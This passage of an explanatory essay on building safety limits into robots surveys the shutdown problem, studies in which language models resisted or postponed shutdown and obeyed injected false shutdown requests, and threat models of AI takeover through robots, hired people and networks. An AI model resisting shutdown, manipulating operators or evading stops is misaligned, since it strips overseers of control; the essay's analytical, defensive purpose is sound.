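| The robot does not put cartons in front of heaters | Benchmarks, supervised trials | Start again |

The maker usually writes the safety case, and an independent assessor should review it. The assessor needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and the assessor's fee shouldn't depend on the verdict. The warehouse operator should check the assumptions about the site, such as whether the floor is flat and whether visitors enter the aisles. In some industries, a regulator also has to accept the case before the machine can run.

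Replacing the AI means reviewing the safety case again, because some of the evidence came from the old model's behaviour. Even the claims about the safety controller need rechecking, since a more capable AI may find a gap that the earlier attackers missed. The new model may also be connected to systems that the old one wasn't, such as the building's doors.

Such replacements are becoming easy. According to Parada, developers can adapt Google's on-device model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A score for the original model may not apply to the adapted one. If the AI runs in the cloud, its supplier could change it without anyone touching the robot, so the operator needs a contract that locks the version.

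A full six-week review would be unworkable for an AI that changes weekly, and operators would soon find ways around it. A maker can reduce the work by basing as many safety claims as possible on the robot's body and safety controller. A routine update might then need only a night of automated attacks on a few fenced robots and a repeat of the supervised trials. A new kind of model or a new task would still need a full review. The signed permit that the robot loads each shift could also specify the approved version of the AI. If a separate security chip detected a different version on the AI's computer, the safety controller would keep the motors off.

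## Whether a general intelligence would let itself be stopped

A stop command that passes through the AI's own software works only if the AI carries it out. Current models usually do, but theorists have argued since 2008 that a more capable AI might not, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, meaning a step towards whatever else the machine is supposed to achieve. Even a robot indifferent to its own survival has to avoid destruction if that would leave its task unfinished. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, cites Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

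Suppose the only goal of the warehouse robot's AI is to move as many cartons as possible in an eight-hour shift. It moves 100 an hour, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will stop it halfway through the shift. If it leaves the stop button alone, it can expect to move 0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 400 = 780 cartons. If it first spends six minutes disabling the button, it moves 790. A program that picks the option with the higher number will disable the button, even without any fear of death.

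*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, gave the missing property its name. The philosopher David Thorstad lists the paper's four conditions for it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

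Soares's team tried to adjust an agent's goal so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and shutting itself down. Such an agent has no reason to repair a broken switch.

One way to make an agent indifferent to being stopped is to compensate it. If someone stops the warehouse robot halfway through the shift, its AI gets credit for the 400 cartons it would have moved. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies a gap in a simple version of this idea. The compensation matches the reward the agent expects once someone can press the button, so the agent may still do better by taking a route where nobody can press it, or by turning itself into an agent that has no button.

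### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the robot uncertain about what people want. In their game, the robot tries to do what is most valuable to a person but can only estimate that value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a stack of unlabelled boxes. With probability 0.8 they are rubbish, and clearing them is worth +10 to the supervisor. With probability 0.2 they are a customer's order, and clearing them is worth −20.

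- Acting at once gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off gives 0.
- Deferring to a supervisor who always judges correctly gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains by leaving its off switch alone, because the supervisor presses it only when the robot's action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever value the robot expects the action to have, as long as it gives some probability to both benefit and harm and the supervisor judges correctly.

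People make mistakes, however. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring gives

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Once e exceeds one third, this falls below 4 and the robot does better by bypassing the supervisor. The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

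A supervisor who approves everything leaves the robot with 4, the same as acting alone. Deferring is worse than acting alone only if the supervisor stops useful acts, and the more often the supervisor does this, the less reason the robot has to defer.

Confidence weakens it too. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the probability that the act is good.

| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
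|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A more capable AI will probably be confident more often, and it may often be right. But when it is confident, it has reason to defer to people only if they almost never make mistakes. A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence justifies, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful.

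The game also covers only a single decision, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for the supervisor. The supervisor's choice is the robot's only source of information, and the original paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

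The most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. An AI that cares only about cartons has no use for the supervisor's judgement, so it still compares 790 with 780.

### Why indifference is hard to build

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to specify. In these theorems, a preference is a pattern in the agent's choices, whether or not it feels anything.

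Under the first theorem, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to tampering as such.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, each short run can tie with at most one long run, because adding a fact to either run breaks the tie. So at most six pairs can tie, and in the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

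Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it would be willing to give up to disable its stop button. In the carton example, the button reduces the AI's output by an average of 20 cartons a shift, so an AI that considers only today's shift would give up to 12 minutes of work to disable it. An AI that considers the next 1,000 shifts would give up as many as 20,000 cartons, or 200 hours of work. Making agents impatient would reduce the danger, but an agent that ignores the future is of little use.

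Developers could instead train the agent to avoid tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of. An agent that never blocks the button itself might still build a decoy, get another agent to block the real one, or talk people out of pressing it. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when tampering offers an unusually large gain.

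### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. In his ice cream example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

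Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The warehouse robot's AI would prefer moving 800 cartons in a full shift to moving 700, and 400 in a half shift to 300. It would have no preference between any full shift and any half shift, however many cartons it moved in either, and would choose between them at random.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent treats its chances of running for any given length of time as fixed and does the best it can for each length. He compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. The agent would not spend even one minute disabling the button. This would hold even if its other goals were bad, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, for use if developers fail to make agents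 that do what people want or that reliably avoid resisting shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this pattern. An agent plays the same small game many times, and on run number i the program multiplies its reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. On the fifth run, choosing long again multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, and choosing short multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or 1.23. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths and has to learn to choose at random.

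The games took place on grids of at most 25 squares, with coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. On grids they had not seen in training, two types of small agent scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for collecting coins and for choosing evenly between shorter and longer games. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 and 0.96 on these measures. Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence. That seems right, because nothing in these games resembles an AI with the means to resist its operators.

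Thorstad objects that the remedy makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, and pressing a delay button gives it time to reach a coin worth 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. The neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

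The loss would be smaller in practice than in the example. In everyday settings, nearly every action leaves some chance of both a short and a long life, and Thornley argues that a neutral agent would then pursue its goals effectively. But it still would not sacrifice anything to keep running longer, even when its owner would want it to. This would probably not be a problem for a warehouse robot, which people charge and repair, but it might be for a probe far from any technician.

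### Doubts about the catastrophic version

Thorstad mainly challenges a stronger claim, that it is hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that neither the theory nor the experiments establish this without substantial further assumptions.

Self-preservation helps with most single goals, but an agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with resisting shutdown. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, so Omohundro's argument implies catastrophe only if one assumes that the agent places little weight on anything a catastrophe would destroy.

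Thorstad also points out that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an agent new information, because it suggests that continuing may be dangerous.

Another formal argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad disputes this assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what most possible goals would favour tells us little about how a particular agent will behave.

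These objections weaken the case for expecting catastrophe. The point about requests is the weakest, because it holds only for an agent that cares what people want, an assumption the off-switch game also depends on. A robot builder also needs less proof. If an AI sometimes keeps a 70 kg machine moving after someone orders it to stop, the machine needs a separate stop, whether or not the AI would ever threaten humanity.

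### What current models do

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a series of simple problems and learned partway through that its computer would shut down before it could finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

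The wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown strongly affected how often the models resisted. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials without that instruction. With it in the user's message, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

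Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. The models had one instruction to finish the task and another to allow shutdown. When the researchers clarified which instruction took priority and how to comply, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

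A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reproduced both results on one model, o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. By the 3/N rule, the true rate with the clarified instructions could still be up to 3 per cent.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (February 2026) reports that a model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

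Newer models do better at obeying shutdown requests when they can tell who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and had seven models continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply no more than 0.3 per cent of the time in any of the three settings.

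The team also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a false shutdown request in a file the model was reading. The table gives results for four of the models on one set of tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
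| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature, the models that rarely obeyed false requests also ignored many genuine ones. Much of the apparent resistance went away once a model could confirm the order, which partly supports the DeepMind explanation. But some resistance remained, and in the tests based on real programming sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the signature. One model confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but still asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

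Even low rates matter for a fleet. If a rate of 0.3 per cent carried over to robots, an order to stop 1,000 of them would leave three running, and a rate of 11.7 per cent would leave 117. The tests also cannot detect the most worrying behaviour, which is manipulating the operator into never requesting a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that did this would score as fully compliant.

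### When willingness does not matter

Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. Its developers can switch it off whatever its goals are, because it does not know about the switch and cannot interfere with it. A general intelligence in a robot would probably know about the stop, but a builder can still keep it from interfering by using a safety controller that cuts the torque without going through the AI's computer. This does not make the AI willing to stop, but it allows people to stop the robot without the AI's cooperation.

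In a fault such as a crashed program, the AI is not resisting the stop, and the separate circuit works as designed. The circuit also works when an AI makes a mistake, such as misunderstanding an order or putting its unfinished task first, as some of the tested models did, because it does not depend on the AI's interpretation. If the AI is still running and cooperates, the stop can also be gentler.

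People who hijack a robot can deceive or replace its AI, so the AI's willingness to be stopped offers no protection. The separate stop still works against a hijacker who has only a network connection, but not against one with tools and enough time.

The point holds only partly for an AI that works against the limits. Once something triggers the circuit, that robot's motors lose torque whatever the AI computes, provided that neither the AI nor anyone helping it has tampered with the hardware. But the circuit does not stop an AI that runs in a data centre, and it cannot ensure that anyone presses the button. Most of the methods Thornley lists, such as hiding bad behaviour, misleading people and making threats, influence the person who might press the button and don't affect the circuit.

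Builders can reduce this weakness by making the robot stop by default, for example when a permit expires at the end of each shift. An AI trying to keep the robot running would then have to win approval every shift, instead of talking someone out of pressing a button. It might still succeed, so the person who issues the permit needs information about the robot that doesn't come from the AI.

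## How limited robot bodies would change the risk from general intelligence

An independent stop lets people halt a robot whether or not its AI cooperates. This reduces the danger from a general intelligence only where that danger comes through robots that have such a stop. A general intelligence could also hire people, spend money and break into computers, so researchers disagree about how much limited robots would help.

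### What robots would add to the danger

Vermeer and colleagues describe robots as arms and legs for which AI could supply the brain. In their view, a robot's abilities multiply the effect of an attack because the abilities that make it useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker. A robot with general AI onboard could also work out the steps of a task alone. A hijacker could then direct thousands of robots by giving the AI a goal, instead of needing about one operator per robot to steer every movement.

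The robots would also already be working in homes, offices and vehicles, so Vermeer and colleagues compare hijacked robots to an insider threat, the security term for an employee who turns against the organisation. The harms they describe grow with the attacker's resources. One person might use robots for stalking, extortion or, at worst, a single attack with mass casualties. An organised group could repeat such attacks, and a hostile state or a misaligned AI could coordinate them across a country. The attacker would run less risk of injury or identification. Recovery could be slow if robots had replaced the people who know how to repair damaged infrastructure.

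These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. The scenarios also leave out robots that a state might build for its own armed forces, and limits on commercial robots would not affect those.

The Physical AI Safety Institute adds that an AI with a body no longer has to persuade people to act for it. It cites a lawsuit which alleges that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami's airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. A robot would have found no truck either, so the case is better evidence of how an AI can use a person than of what a robot would have done. The institute concedes that today's AI would find it easier to get people to act than to control a robot, but it expects that to change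 soon.

### Whether an AI could do without people

An AI also depends on people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people operate the power plants behind every data centre, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, called an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. Such a population would need robots to repair the power grid, mine materials and make chips.

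Michael Vermeer, the RAND paper's lead author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to have that objective, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people. Limits on robots mainly affect the last of these. They do little about the other three. For example, an AI might control a chemical plant over a network without using any robots.

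Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could make people do the physical work, and would be in no hurry. Cotra likewise thinks an AI could take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. So limiting robots would probably do more to keep an AI dependent on people than to stop it from gaining power over them.

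That dependence still matters, and it is stronger the more people the AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate how quickly the number might fall. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. If robots cut the number to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining jobs are scattered. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of its work still needs somebody there.

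Builders could keep robots dependent on many people by reserving some repair work for humans. This would do little to slow the growth of a robot economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. But an AI that needed those workers would still have a reason to keep them alive and willing to work.

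### Acting through people, money and networks

The main argument against relying on limited robots is that a general intelligence would not need robots to be dangerous. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could earn money, recruit allies by promises or threats, and have those allies rent property and servers that nobody else could easily shut down. He compares the threat to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet, where their lack of bodies on Earth would be little comfort.

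Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that to act physically, a rogue AI needs either robots or people who will work for it. He imagines one paying people to wear sensor gloves so that it could guide their hands while collecting training data.

People are less reliable tools than robots because they can refuse, misunderstand, leave or call the police, and each new helper might talk. Karnofsky's scenario also eventually includes robots that build military equipment and robots made with hidden back doors. Limits on robots would make that stage harder, but they would do nothing against the earlier stages, in which the AI steals, defrauds and persuades. Most of what makes the scenario frightening happens in those earlier stages.

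### Machines of its own

An AI that found the existing robots too weak might have stronger ones built. Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that the machinery is ordinary. A humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Using US data on what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

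Most of that economy's workers would not look like people. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* describes the usual picture of humanoids replacing factory workers as cartoonish. If they are right, limits that apply only to humanoids would miss the main way machines could make more machines. An excavator needs powerful motors to do its job, so its limits would have to come from fences, safety controllers, permits and keys.

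Building takes time, however. Even with willing investors and no hostility from anyone, Binder expects the economy's total production to double in several years and electricity generation to double in about four. A hostile AI would have to get factories, materials and power without alarming the people who supply them. Until its own machines were ready, it would have to rely on the robots already sold, with their built-in limits.

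### Robots too clumsy to matter

Lee thinks the danger from robots is far off because today's robots don't work well enough. He thinks their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is too expensive to run. He also distrusts forecasts of rapid growth. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not widespread. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 per cent, with a median of 50 years, while Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years.

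Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why current humanoids are so limited. Cotra suspects that software holds them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, an update could make a clumsy robot competent overnight, with only its original safety limits in place. If Lee is right, competent robots will need new bodies, and builders will have another chance to add limits. The case for adding limits early therefore depends on something like Cotra's view, but adding them unnecessarily would do less harm than waiting would if she is right.

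Poor reliability also limits what a hijacker could do with robots. If they broke down weekly, the hijacker would soon lose the fleet unless someone repaired it. But this offers no protection against an attack that lasts an afternoon, and manufacturers are working hard, for good commercial reasons, to make robots more reliable.

### A million robots, nearly all of them limited

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that malicious makers may ignore any restriction. Binder argues more broadly that if one country rejects robots, production moves to another, and someone will always be tempted by the profits. His argument is weaker against limits than against a ban, because a country that requires limits still gets most of the work robots can do. But some robots without limits will exist, and the harm they can do depends on how many there are and where they are.

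Suppose a million robots are in use, spread evenly over 500 cities.

| | 95 per cent limited | 99.9 per cent limited |
|---|---|---|
| Robots without limits | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited robots per city | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that a given robot is unlimited | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra robots an attacker could use after finding a flaw common to all the limited ones | 950,000 | 999,000 |

Accidents fall in proportion to the number of robots without limits. At the higher coverage, a robot that someone meets at random is 50 times less likely to be one without limits.

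An attack that needs many robots in one place may become impossible if enough robots have limits. Suppose it needs 50. An attacker would have 100 unlimited robots in each city if 95 per cent of robots were limited, but only two if 99.9 per cent were. The attacker could bring in more by lorry, but that takes time and people may notice. Real robots would also be unevenly spread, and a single warehouse with 50 unlimited ones would be enough for the attack.

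Limiting a larger share of robots helps much less against an attacker who needs only one robot and can choose which one. Two robots without limits in a city are enough for someone who wants to open one valve, and a robot with limits might work just as well.

Higher coverage doesn't help if all the limited robots share a weakness. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in a safety controller that every maker uses. At 99.9 per cent coverage, the attacker can expect to control the 1,000 robots without limits plus 1 per cent of the other 999,000, or about 11,000 robots on average. About 10,000 of those come from the shared flaw. Once coverage is this high, a maker or regulator would gain more from making the controllers different from one another than from adding limits to the last 1,000 robots.

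If the limited robots instead used ten unrelated controller designs, each with the same 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one design had a flaw would rise to nearly 10 per cent. But a single flaw would expose only about 100,000 robots, and the chance of all ten designs failing together would be negligible. This would replace a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent ones, which seems right if the worst harms need very large numbers of robots. The designs would have to be truly unrelated, because ten makers who buy the same chip share any flaw in it. A common controller might also be better tested than any of the ten.

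Weak motors are the best protection against a shared software flaw because they would still limit all 999,000 robots after an attacker took them over.

### What each limit does in each case

The table compares the main kinds of limit across the four increasingly difficult cases, assuming builders have installed them as the earlier sections describe.

| Limit | Fault | AI that errs | Hijacking by people | AI that works against the limits |
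|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, light, slow body | Prevents most serious blows; leaves falls | Prevents most serious blows; leaves knives, valves and fires | Prevents most unarmed assaults; delays heavy work; leaves the use of tools | Same as for a hijacker; leaves many weak robots acting together |
| Separate safety controller | Prevents nearly all unsafe speeds and approaches | Same; leaves harms that depend on what an action means | Prevents the same harms if the attacker has only a network connection; delays one with tools | Prevents the same harms until the AI finds a gap or a helper |
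| Independent stop | Prevents further movement; leaves the load and any fall | Prevents further harm once someone notices | Prevents further use once someone presses it; delays an attacker with tools | Prevents further use of that robot; leaves AI running elsewhere |
| Bounded autonomy | Prevents a lost robot from leaving its site | Prevents acts outside the list; leaves wrongly approved ones | Delays the hijacker until the permit expires or someone forges another | Delays the AI; leaves it free to persuade supervisors |
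| Cap on onboard computing | Leaves faults untouched | Leaves errors untouched, and may cause more | Prevents some large models from running on board; leaves remote control | Same as for a hijacker; delays the AI only until smaller models are good enough |
| Keys, seals and signed software | Leaves faults untouched, and can slow repairs | Prevents accidental changes to the limits | Prevents most removal from a distance; delays removal by hand | Delays removal; leaves hired helpers and stolen keys |

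"Prevents" here means "makes rare", because any of these measures can fail. The entries for faults and errors are based on ordinary engineering experience. The last column deserves much less confidence because it is based on reasoning about an AI that nobody has built yet.

From left to right across the table, the limits prevent less and delay more. The right-hand columns still matter if people can make use of the delay.

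### What people can do with a delay

If an attacker can remove a limit with a software update, a million robots might lose it in one night. If removing it instead takes a helper with tools 30 minutes per robot, 10,000 robots would take 5,000 hours of work, or 25 days for 20 helpers each working 10 hours a day.

Slow work also gives people more chances to notice the alterations. If each altered robot has an independent 1 per cent chance of being reported, the chance of no reports from the first 500 is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. The helpers would alter the 500th robot on the second day. After a report, the owners could halt the fleet, cut the AI's network connection and inspect the other 9,500 robots. This safeguard fails if the reports go to the AI, or if the owners ignore them to avoid stopping production.

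Limits might also slow an AI that was using robots to build more robots. Going from 1,000 machines to 50,000 takes about 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling a year, raising coverage from 95 to 99.9 per cent in the example would gain more than five years. That overstates the delay if the AI has access to normal factories, because it could order robots much faster. But 1,000 robots without mines or chip plants might never double at all.

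A more serious problem is that an AI could wait. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as most people do before a revolution, so he doubts that early warnings would give enough notice. A 25-day delay matters little to an AI that can wait. But waiting doesn't help it overcome weak motors if each new generation of robots has them too. The AI may also have reasons to hurry, since its developers could replace it or improve the safeguards in the meantime.

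### Power over the switch

A switch that can stop a fleet of robots, even if it can't steer them, gives its holder power over everyone who depends on them. A hospital that lifts its patients with robots could hardly refuse a supplier that threatened to turn them off during a price dispute. A government might make the same threat against a newspaper's printing plant or a region that had voted against it. Most humanoids now come from China, so the Chinese state could gain access to many of the switches. Vermeer and colleagues worry about spying and sabotage if Chinese firms become the main suppliers to the United States.

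Control over what the robots do is more dangerous than control over the ability to stop them. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that whoever controls a great many capable robots could be extremely difficult to remove from power. Perlo and colleagues think that concentrated ownership of robots might eventually help someone stage a coup. Alt and colleagues explain that a coup has always needed thousands of soldiers to cooperate, whereas one with a sufficiently automated army would need only a few people at the top. Binder extends the argument to peacetime, arguing that rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens and that full automation could put every government in that position.

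Bounded autonomy can restore some of the lost check on a robot owner's power, depending on who issues the permits. If each supervisor issues permits for 20 robots at the start of every shift, an owner who wants to misuse 100,000 robots needs the cooperation of 5,000 supervisors, compared with perhaps one person if headquarters issues all the permits. Local permits therefore protect against the owner as well as against hijackers, though only if headquarters can't override them. This would be much harder to achieve in the armed forces, because the government that commands the robots also writes the rules.

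Three independent bodies, such as the maker, a regulator and a users' association, could also each hold a key to the fleet-wide stop, with any two able to stop the fleet. If each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to act in an emergency, the stop fails about 0.7 per cent of the time. If each has a 1 per cent chance of turning its key for a bad reason, the chance of a wrongful stop is about 0.03 per cent. Both risks are lower than with a single key holder, as long as the three are independent. Getting two of them to agree takes longer, so each site still needs its own stop buttons for emergencies that can't wait.

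### More robots because they seem safe

Effective safety limits may lead people to use more robots in more places. If limits cut injuries per robot by 90 per cent and the number of robots then grows tenfold, total injuries stay the same. People might reasonably accept that in return for ten times the work. But the risk from a flaw the robots share gets worse, because an attacker who finds one gains control of ten times as many machines.

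Agility already wants its newest humanoid to work without barriers because the robot can respond to people nearby. Letting robots work safely around people is the normal purpose of a safety function. But it would be a mistake to treat success against faults and errors as evidence of protection against hijackers or a hostile AI. A robot could go ten years without bumping into anyone and still have a stop circuit that an attacker can disable.

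Dependence on robots also makes a kill switch harder to use. Alt and colleagues describe how people redesign workplaces around machines and lose the practical knowledge to do the work, or even to supervise it. In the first year, a warehouse could stop its robots and send staff into the aisles with trolleys. Ten years later, it may have no trolleys, no trained staff and aisles too narrow for people. The switch would still work, but the manager would have a strong reason not to press it, especially on an uncertain warning. A site could guard against this by running one shift a month without robots, which would also show how long it could manage in a real stop.

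Safety limits probably increase the number of robots more in some places than in others. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. Factories will therefore buy robots with or without good limits, so adding limits there is almost pure gain. In homes, the Physical AI Safety Institute expects people to reject robots that fail as often as today's models do, so better safety could bring in millions of robots that people would not otherwise buy. Those robots would have hands and cameras and would operate near children, often with no trained person there to press the stop.

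## Getting the limits into robots in time: cost, standards and law

Most families who buy a robot will keep the motors, wiring and stop circuit it came with, so someone has to decide on built-in limits before factories reach full output. Most of the rules that could require such limits are due in 2027 and 2028.

### The case for acting early

Vermeer and colleagues argue that robotics offers an unusual chance to build in safety limits early. In many older machines, engineers added network connections to control systems that weren't designed for them. Robots and their AI are still developing together, so changing designs, standards and system architecture is fairly easy and cheap. As robots spread, users' habits will become harder to change too, and they think it will probably be too late to start adding limits once the technology has arrived.

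The longer makers wait to add safety controllers, the more robots will need refitting. If they sell 100,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly what Chinese officials expect from their own factories, and sales then double every year, they will have sold about 500,000 by mid-2028. If a technician needed two hours to fit a controller to each one, the work would take a million hours, or a year's work for nearly 600 people, not counting travel.

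The same growth also weakens the argument, because the early robots soon become a small share of the total. In this example, the 500,000 would be a third of all humanoids sold by the end of 2029 and 4 per cent by the end of 2032. But an attacker who needs 50 robots without limits in one city cares about their number, not their share, and 500,000 is ten times the 50,000 left without limits in the earlier example of a million robots with 95 per cent coverage.

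How long the early robots last also matters. Factory arms often run for more than ten years, but today's humanoids may wear out or become obsolete in three or four. If so, most of the early humanoids will be scrap before a general AI could use them. The argument from long service lives is therefore stronger for arms and wheeled robots than for the humanoids that get most of the attention.

### The risk of fixing the wrong limits

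Some limits chosen now will probably prove wrong, because nobody has yet seen a general intelligence control a robot. A mistake in the hardware lasts as long as the robot, and one in a standard can last longer. ISO took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots.

A bad limit can also push buyers towards robots with no limits. If a rule capped every robot arm at the force needed to lift a 15 kg box, a hospital that needed a robot to lift patients would have to find a supplier that didn't follow the rule.

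Novanta, a supplier that takes part in ISO's work on humanoids, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them, because AI-driven control is changing quickly.

Builders can avoid much of the problem by building in the hardware that enforces a limit and leaving the limit's value adjustable. The warehouse robot's limit of 0.35 m/s near people may prove too low or too high. A technician with a key can correct it in five minutes, but only if the robot already has a safety controller, sensors wired to it and two lines that cut the torque. Those parts deal with distance, speed and current, so they will be useful whatever AI controls the robot.

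The objection is stronger against limits that depend on a guess about the AI, such as a cap on onboard memory or a legal definition of "narrow" AI. Lawmakers would do better to put those limits in rules they can revise every year or two.

### What has to go in at the factory

| Measure | When builders can add it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
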